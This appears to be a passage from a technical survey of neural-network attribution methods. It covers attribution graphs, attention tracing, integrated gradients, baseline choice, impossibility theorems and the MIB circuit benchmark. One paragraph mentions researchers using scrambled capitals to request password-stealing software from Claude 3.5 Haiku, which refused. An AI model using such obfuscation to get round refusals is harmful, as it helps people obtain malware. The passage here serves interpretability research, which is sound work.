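Ameisen and colleagues first replace a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Running the model this way, with attention and normalization unchanged, is a demanding test because errors in early layers carry into later ones. For their 18-layer model, the version with a 10-million-feature transcoder gave the same top token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. To keep easy cases from inflating this figure, they used only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

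A replacement model that picks a different token from the original half the time can't explain the original's output, so *Circuit Tracing* builds a local replacement model for each prompt it studies. At every layer and token, the local model adds a constant equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. It also freezes the attention weights and normalization divisors at their original values. The local model then matches the original's activations and logits exactly, but it would do so however bad the transcoder was. If the transcoder always returned zero, the constants would supply the MLPs' entire output.

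The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that switch features on and off. Once we fix the set of active features, everything else is linear, so this set plays the same role as the activation pattern of a ReLU network.

The graph has a node for each token's embedding, each active feature, each added-back error and each output logit considered. The edge from one feature to a later one is calculated in essentially the same way as Dunefsky and colleagues' contributions between transcoder features:

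edge weight = activation of the earlier feature × virtual weight

The virtual weight here sums the contributions of every route between the two features, through the residual stream and through attention heads. A route through a head includes the head's frozen attention weight as a factor. If the earlier feature's activation is 3, the fixed matrices along the route contribute a factor of 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.8, the route adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 to the later feature's pre-activation. One backward pass from a node, with the frozen quantities detached, gives all the edges into it.

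Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edge weights and rescale the weights into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. If a feature supplies 60% of the input to a node, and that node supplies half of the input to the logit, the feature has an influence of 0.3 along that path. Adding up all its paths gives the feature's total influence. By default, they keep the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, then, among the remaining edges, those that account for 98% of the influence. This usually leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

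The results for one prompt show what the graph loses through pruning. Completeness is roughly the share of the nodes' input that the graph traces to tokens and features rather than to errors or pruned nodes. Influential nodes count for more.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then group the remaining features by hand, because several features often have the same function. In one graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters for the prompt.

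### An acronym, and a word that seems not to matter

That graph comes from the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the right place, and those for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. All three paths lead to features that promote the token "DAG". Other features activate when the text is in the middle of an acronym that starts with N.

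The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the attention heads attend. The graph can't show this effect because it treats the attention weights as constants. A small score in an attribution graph therefore means only that little information from the word reached the output along the frozen routes, and the word may still have helped determine those routes.

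The errors can also hide the important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no inputs, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

The graph also omits features that stay off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one needs to know why those features were off. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing this prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

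### Testing a graph by changing features

The local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly at one prompt, but it may compute that output differently. Ameisen and colleagues test whether it does by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

In the acronym example, the researchers reversed the sign of each group's activations. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as predicted. On the prompt 36 + 59, reversing the features for a number ending in 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit changed as if the model had added 9 to 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92, so the researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

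Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. The researchers also held the attention weights fixed in the original model during the test. A direct edge is then almost certain to be confirmed, because the effect of one feature on the next is the same fixed multiplication that produced the edge. The informative results are the indirect effects, where changing one feature affects a second, which affects a third. The researchers usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero did too little.

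Two broader tests give a better idea of accuracy. In the first, the researchers switched off each feature in the graph across 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. In the second, they made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the responses diverged more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization divisors are responsible, since in the original model these would shrink or grow along with the change.

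The choice of transcoder can also change the apparent mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But in the longer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph omits part of its mechanism.

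### Explaining where a model attends

Attribution with frozen attention is least useful for prompts where the whole task is choosing what to copy. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph correctly shows that information about "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" token, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token rather than another, which is what we want to know.

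Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, go back to the step before softmax, where a head gives each pair of positions a score. Leaving aside complications such as how the model encodes position, the score is

score = (vector at the current position) · M · (vector at the earlier position)

where M is a fixed matrix for the head. If we write both vectors as sums of features, plus a bias and an error, and multiply out the brackets, each term involves one feature from the current position and one from the earlier position. The terms add up to the score, so we can sort them and see which pairs of features attracted the head's attention.

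Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads carried each effect. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so there are far too many to check when the features are many layers apart. They therefore use features from sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and involves no chains. In the earlier graphs, transcoders made effects through the MLP layers linear, which helped make those graphs exact. With sparse autoencoders, these effects are only gradients at the prompt being studied.

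For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copied the name scored "Sally" highly because it was a name, and especially because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already passed the first "Sally" token the information that it followed "Aunt". To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only when calculating the relevant heads' scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. They had to do this for 3% to 10% of all heads, because later heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many were enough.

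A multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended gave a similar result. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because of the letter B in the list of options. The new method found heads that attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the answer. But error nodes obscured most of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

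Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that a model asked whether a banana is yellow works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the one in the question, as they had expected. Some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the calculation of these heads' attention scores was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 without first computing the answer.

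These explanations are still incomplete, because attention weights, like the probabilities computed from logits, depend only on differences between scores. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", we also need to know why the other words scored lower. The method calculates the terms for those words too, but someone has to search through them by hand.

### Tests that let attention change

A test that holds attention fixed cannot detect the effects of changes in attention, which the graph leaves out. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) let attention respond normally, using Google's Gemma-2-2B and prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their method runs the model on a few related prompts, checks which words activate each feature in an attribution graph, and sorts the features into labelled groups. For example,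 a feature that is consistently active on "Texas" goes in the Texas group.

The researchers then tried to change the answer by suppressing the groups for one state and amplifying those for another. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. They tried seven combinations of groups per pair and searched for a strength that worked, so these are best-case rates, but the random features had the same advantage.

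More methods were compared on the 49 pairs with Texas as the target. The automatic groups worked for 40 of these pairs, and groups labelled by people worked for 38. Choosing the features with the most influence in the graph, without using labels, worked for at most six. So high influence in a graph is not enough to identify the features that would change the answer to a particular alternative. The swaps test whether the groups have the right labels, but not whether the edges between the groups are right.

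*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images by refining noise in several steps, with separate streams for the prompt and the image. Each graph freezes attention and normalization for one step and explains the pre-activation of one feature. The researchers then changed features during generation, letting attention respond. In ten of these experiments, annotators judged the images without knowing which change had produced them.

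At the first of four steps, about 90% of the total attribution in the graphs came from the text stream. By the last step, about 95% came from the image stream. Removing a concept through its text features should therefore work only in the early steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

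The graphs also showed features that a search by activation would miss. One text feature is active on "dog" and has many negative edges to cat features. Suppressing only the dog features turned a dog into a cat in one of 36 images, while also reversing this text feature did so in 36.1% of images. The two tests used different intervention strengths, so the difference may not be entirely due to the extra feature.

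The fairest comparison uses objects that the model keeps making red even when the prompt specifies another color, such as a white stop sign. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the image-stream feature for red and three text features, varying only how they chose the text features.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
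| Red feature and three often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from its graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage in colour over using the features that are often active together was not statistically significant. Its main benefit was that fewer objects were destroyed. The changes multiplied activations by −80, which is far from the point where the frozen formula is exact. The results show that the graph is useful for choosing which features to change, but they hardly test its individual edge weights.

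Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, compare whole graphs instead of features. They gave Llama-3 8B questions along with retrieved documents and built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three data sets. In the graphs for correct answers, paths were longer and influence was spread over more tokens, while the graphs for incorrect answers depended more on a few tokens and on early layers. The difference could help detect errors, but harder questions might produce both the different graphs and the wrong answers. The model also selects the relevant passage partly through attention, which these graphs treat as fixed.

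## Does the explanation predict what the model will do?

An explanation should help someone predict how the output will change when the input changes. The local linear formula predicts this exactly inside its activation region but can be badly wrong outside it, even in the small example network.

At A = (3, 1), the formula is x₁ − 3x₂ + 3 and the output is 3. If x₂ rises to 2.5, the formula predicts −1.5, but the network returns 6. The network can't return −1.5 for any input, because its output is a sum of two ReLU outputs with positive weights. The path from A to (3, 2.5) crosses three regions.

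| x₂ | Coefficient of x₂ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 3 | +1.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 6 | +3 |
| Total | | +3 |

The formula at A is correct for the first third of the path. After that, u₂ switches on at 1.5 and u₁ switches off at 2.

### Different networks with the same formula

We can't work out the network's output at (3, 2.5) from the formula at A. The neuron u₂ is off throughout A's region, so its output weight of 3 has no effect there. If we replace the 3 with any other number w, the formula at A and the region's boundaries stay the same. But at (3, 2.5), where u₂ is 2 and u₁ is off, the network now returns 2w, which we can make any number by choosing w.

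The same argument works for any region. If two networks agree inside a region and differ outside it, they have the same formula in that region. Any explanation that depends only on the formula is therefore the same for both networks, so it can't predict both correctly where they differ. Knowing the region's boundaries shows how far one can trust the formula, but not what the network does beyond them.

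This limits only what one can learn from a single formula. Anyone with the weights can still run the network on the new input or compute the formula that applies there.

### Saturation

A coefficient can also be zero for an input that was decisive. Suppose a network combines the signals of two smoke detectors, s₁ and s₂, each either 0 or 1:

h = ReLU(1 − s₁ − s₂)

alarm = 1 − h

If both detectors are triggered, the pre-activation of h is −1, so the neuron is inactive, the alarm is 1 and both coefficients are zero. This is called saturation. Once the signals are strong enough, a small change in either doesn't change the alarm.

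*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network like this to show that removing one input at a time has the same problem. Switching off either detector alone leaves the alarm at 1, and only switching off both brings it to 0.

They also show that contributions can jump when the output hardly changes. For example, suppose a neuron subtracts 10 from its input before applying ReLU. When the input is 9.99, the output and the input's contribution are both 0. When the input is 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the input contributes 10.01 and the bias contributes −10.

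DeepLIFT explains the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a reference input. It compares each neuron's value with its reference value and passes credit for the difference back layer by layer. If both detectors are 0 in the reference input, each gets half the credit for the alarm.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also start from a reference input, which they call a baseline. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the coefficients along the way:

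score = (input value − baseline value) × average coefficient along the line

In a ReLU network, this average weights each region's coefficient by the share of the line in that region. For the smoke detectors, the coefficients are 1 on the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 on the second half, so each detector gets a score of 0.5. On the line from A to (3, 2.5), the three coefficients of x₂ average 2. Multiplying by the change of 1.5 in x₂ gives a score of 3, which equals the rise in the output.

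The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, researchers estimate the average from the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line. For a network without biases and a baseline of zeros, one point is enough, because scaling the input never switches a gate. Each score is then a coefficient times its input value.

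Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT because it can score the same input features differently for two networks that compute the same function. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the gradients of the whole function.

Paths other than the straight line divide the same total differently. For example, a model might output min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is smaller along the whole line. The Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, averages over every possible order, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values,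 but they admit that preferring either answer here seems somewhat subjective.

### What the baseline costs

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the baseline determines what counts as the absence of an input. These are the integrated gradients for the example network at (3, 2.5), where the output is 6, with two baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
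|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 3.09 | 1.91 |

If x₂ stays at 2.5, the output is 6 for every x₁ between 2.5 and 4.5. Yet with zeros as the baseline, x₁ gets a score of 3.09 and appears to matter more than x₂. That score correctly describes the path from (0, 0), but it would mislead someone who wants to know what a moderate change in x₁ would do.

Many implementations use a baseline of zeros by default. For images this is usually a black image, so black pixels again score zero. The line from the baseline also passes through very dark copies of the image, which may look nothing like the training data. Training does little to control the gradients at these copies, but they still count towards the average. Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline avoids some of these problems, but the scores then cover only what the sharp image adds to the blurred one.

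The choice of baseline has a large effect on test results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scores methods on 500 ImageNet photographs with DiffID, which combines insertion and deletion tests. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred one. The paper's own method replaces the straight line from baseline to image with a path that adds coarse structure before fine detail. Its scores stayed between 0.314 and 0.345.

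One can also average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods that do this, including expected gradients, which usually draws its baselines from the data. Averaging makes the scores depend less on any one baseline, but they still depend on the set of baselines used.

Tests that delete pixels also need a baseline to replace them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, the choice of baseline determines which methods score best on the deletion test. The best methods include integrated gradients and the gradient times the input if zeros replace the pixels, and the plain gradient if random noise does. A good deletion score therefore partly reflects a match between how the method and the test represent missing pixels.

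### The impossibility theorems

Do integrated gradients at least predict whether raising an input will raise the output? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that they can't do so reliably. The theorems, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, cover every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, or minus the average output if there are several baselines.
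- It is linear. If the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, then each input's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

A network with one input is enough to show the idea. Consider two functions, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

f(x) = 0.5x

g(x) = 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1)

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 for both. But at x = 2, f is rising and g is falling. If x were an applicant's income and the output a credit score, an applicant scored by f and one scored by g would need opposite advice.

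Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any score an input could have and any behaviour of the output as that input varies within some distance of its current value, some model has both. The result requires the set of possible models to be rich enough to include the necessary piecewise linear functions, which ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size can compute. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, for example. The baseline must also include values outside the range of interest.

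"No better than random guessing" is a claim about the worst case here. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls. The probability of deciding correctly has a lowest value among models whose output rises, and another among models whose output falls. By the theorem, these two values add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, with 0.5 for each.

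This worst-case result means that nobody can rely on integrated gradients without knowing more about the network, not that they are wrong half the time on networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result. For the very simple curves axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

The coefficients of the local linear formula are not complete in this sense, so the theorems don't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to tell reliably whether the output is sensitive to an input, provided the changes are small enough. Integrated gradients and SHAP can fail even at this, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the point being explained. Predictions from the gradient can be wrong when the change someone cares about is larger than the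 linear region, as in the example network.

Bilodeau and colleagues used five tables of data, such as credit applications and shellfish measurements, and three sets of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then varied one input by up to 10% of its range to test whether raising it gives a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to it.

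SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests varied one pixel at a time, and a single pixel rarely matters much, so they are weaker evidence of whether a method can find an important object.

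Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the estimated treatment benefit. The conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values alone don't establish it.

They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out whether an input matters, one can change it in many ways and check whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changes of up to 5% in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. This test never raises a false alarm and finds a real effect more than 90% of the time. However, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so testing all the pixels of an image together would be impractical.

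For a single input to a ReLU network, we can get the exact output for every value by following the input from wall to wall, as in the table at the start of this section, so we don't need random trials.

### Near-identical inputs with different explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found pairs of images that look the same to a person and get the same label from the network, but have very different explanations. In one pair, the explanation highlighted a truck in the first image and a cloud above the truck in the second.

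Even after adding random noise too faint to notice easily to 512 ImageNet photographs, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from the gradient, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. This measure is strict, since a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to change deliberately.

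Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that they could make the explanation of one image resemble that of a completely different image while the network's outputs stayed almost the same. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried.

Their account starts from the set of inputs that share one output value. In a ReLU network, this set is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp angles, and the gradient is always perpendicular to the piece it is on. Crossing from one piece to the next can therefore turn the gradient abruptly while the output stays the same. To measure this, they replace ReLU with a smooth version:

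softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

With a large β, this is almost the same as ReLU, and with a small β, it bends gradually. They prove a limit on how much the direction of the gradient can change between two inputs with the same output:

change in direction ≤ β × C × distance

C depends on the weights, and the distance is measured along the set of inputs with that output. The bound loosens as β grows, so it guarantees nothing for ReLU itself.

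Ghorbani and colleagues defend the explanation methods by arguing that the gradient is correct for both images. It measures the network's sensitivity at one input, and that sensitivity differs between the two images. Similarly, the coefficients of −3 and +3 on either side of x₂ = 1.5 in the example network are both correct. The instability is therefore in the network. This is a good defence of the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't help a doctor who took the highlighted area to be the evidence for a diagnosis.

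Dombrowski and colleagues recommend smoothing the explanation without changing the prediction. They compute the gradient on a copy of the network that uses softplus with β around 1. This largely restored the original explanations of the altered images and made new alterations much less effective, though still possible. SmoothGrad worked about as well but needs 10 to 50 gradients instead of one.

A smoothed coefficient describes how the output changes across a range of inputs, rather than within a single linear region. In the example network, with x₁ at 3, the coefficient of x₂ is −3 for three quarters of the range from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 2 and +3 for the rest, so its average is −1.5. No region on this path has that coefficient, but it correctly describes the overall change in the output, which falls from 6 to 3 across the range.

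### A benchmark for language models

Researchers used to test each new method on tasks they chose themselves, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to fix this. One half of it tests how well a method finds a circuit, the part of a language model that does a particular task.

In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The benchmark pairs each prompt with a counterfactual one, for instance a version where the answer is "John". It keeps the circuit running on the original prompt and gives everything outside the circuit the values from the counterfactual one. It then measures how strongly the model still prefers the original answer:

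faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer. Suppose this difference is 4 for the full model, −4 if nothing keeps its original value, and 2 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8, or 0.75.

Larger circuits usually do better, so the benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarises the results with two scores. CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve, measures how well a method finds the parts of the model that help with the answer, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best. It measures how closely the circuits match the full model's behaviour, including the effect of any parts that work against the answer.

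Gradient-based methods did very well. The simplest multiplies the change in each connection's signal by the gradient at a single point, which gives a linear prediction of the effect of replacing that signal. Another averages the gradient over five points, as in integrated gradients. These are some of the CMD scores.

| Task and model | Random circuit | Gradient at one point | Integrated gradients |
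|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 11 combinations | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Averaging over several points helped a lot in one case, but the single gradient was nearly as good overall and better on three of the 11 combinations. These results look much better than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, but the question is easier because the benchmark tests which parts matter for a whole task, averaged over many prompts, and fixes in advance what will replace them.

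More surprisingly, measuring the exact effect of replacing each connection was not always best. This method scored 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because the exact method is so slow. They also note that testing connections one at a time doesn't show what happens when many change together. Testing the smoke detectors one at a time has the same problem, since each looks unnecessary while the other is on.

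*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and removing components with unstable effects each worked particularly well for finding circuits in a later competition based on the benchmark.

### Learning the scores

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the current leader, learns a score for each component. It repeatedly picks a random number of components to keep. The highest-scoring components mostly keep their original values, and the rest move towards their counterfactual ones. After each step, the method adjusts the scores so that the model better preserves its original answer. The resulting ranking should work for circuits of any size.

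Arora and colleagues prove that a single training step of the method gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Later steps can correct this estimate by trying out many components together.

On the benchmark's official leaderboard, Matryoshka attribution has an average CPR of 5.6, and the runner-up has 1.95. A circuit that behaved exactly like the full model at every size would score 1, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a closer match. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the original answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out parts that work against it. Such circuits are useful for finding what supports an answer, but they don't reproduce what the model does.

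Arora and colleagues criticise CPR themselves. Because faithfulness has no upper limit, very high values at some circuit sizes can offset poor ones at others. Large circuits also dominate the area, and a random ranking scores about 0.25 because the largest circuits contain nearly everything. They propose another measure, compactness, which is based on how often the circuit still favours the original answer and gives small circuits more weight.

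By that measure, gradient-based scores are still competitive. Integrated gradients did slightly better than the standard version of Matryoshka attribution for some kinds of component and worse for others. A version of Matryoshka attribution trained more often on small circuits did better than integrated gradients, but this training made its CPR somewhat worse. The weaker gradient methods and Matryoshka attribution identified similar attention heads as important, but not similar MLP blocks.

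The impossibility theorems don't apply to Matryoshka attribution, because only the order of its scores matters and the scores don't have to add up to a particular value. It also follows Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to optimise directly for the question one wants to answer. But it produces one ranking for a whole task, so it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. Arora and colleagues leave scores for individual examples to future work.

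Long answers are harder to explain because a language model reads its own earlier words, so a word in the prompt can affect later words of the answer indirectly, through earlier ones. The usual method adds up only the direct effects of each prompt word on each word of the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) adds the indirect effects by multiplying the shares of influence along each path, as in the pruning of attribution graphs. This improved existing methods by up to 40% on average. But it also sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show which words counted against the answer.

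### Training the model for the test

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make prediction part of the definition of faithfulness. They require two things of an explanation:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of a given set of changes to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for those changes.

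The local linear formula meets the first condition perfectly for changes within its region. But the change from A to (3, 2.5) leaves the region, and the formula predicts a fall of 4.5 when the output rises by 3, so the tolerance would have to be at least 7.5. Madsen and colleagues make the same criticism of gradients in general. People usually want to know what happens if a word is removed, which is not a tiny change.

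The second condition addresses a problem with methods that replace a word with zeros or a random token. The model's training data may not have included such inputs, so its output could reflect the unfamiliar replacement rather than the importance of the missing word.

They therefore trained a model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words. A mask means "no information here", and masks appear throughout the model's training. To score a word, they mask it and measure how much the output changes. The model also passes its final vector through a layer of named concepts. Each concept adds a separate amount to each logit, as does a remainder that no concept explains, so changing a concept at that layer has exactly the predicted effect on the logits. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models on standard benchmarks, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation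 in training.

Using a mask the model was trained on solves only part of the problem. If two words in a text give the same information, like the two smoke detectors, masking either one may change nothing while masking both changes the answer. Adding the single-word scores would then predict no change for the pair, so the explanation would fail the agreement test. Masking a word also doesn't show what the model would do if a different word replaced it.
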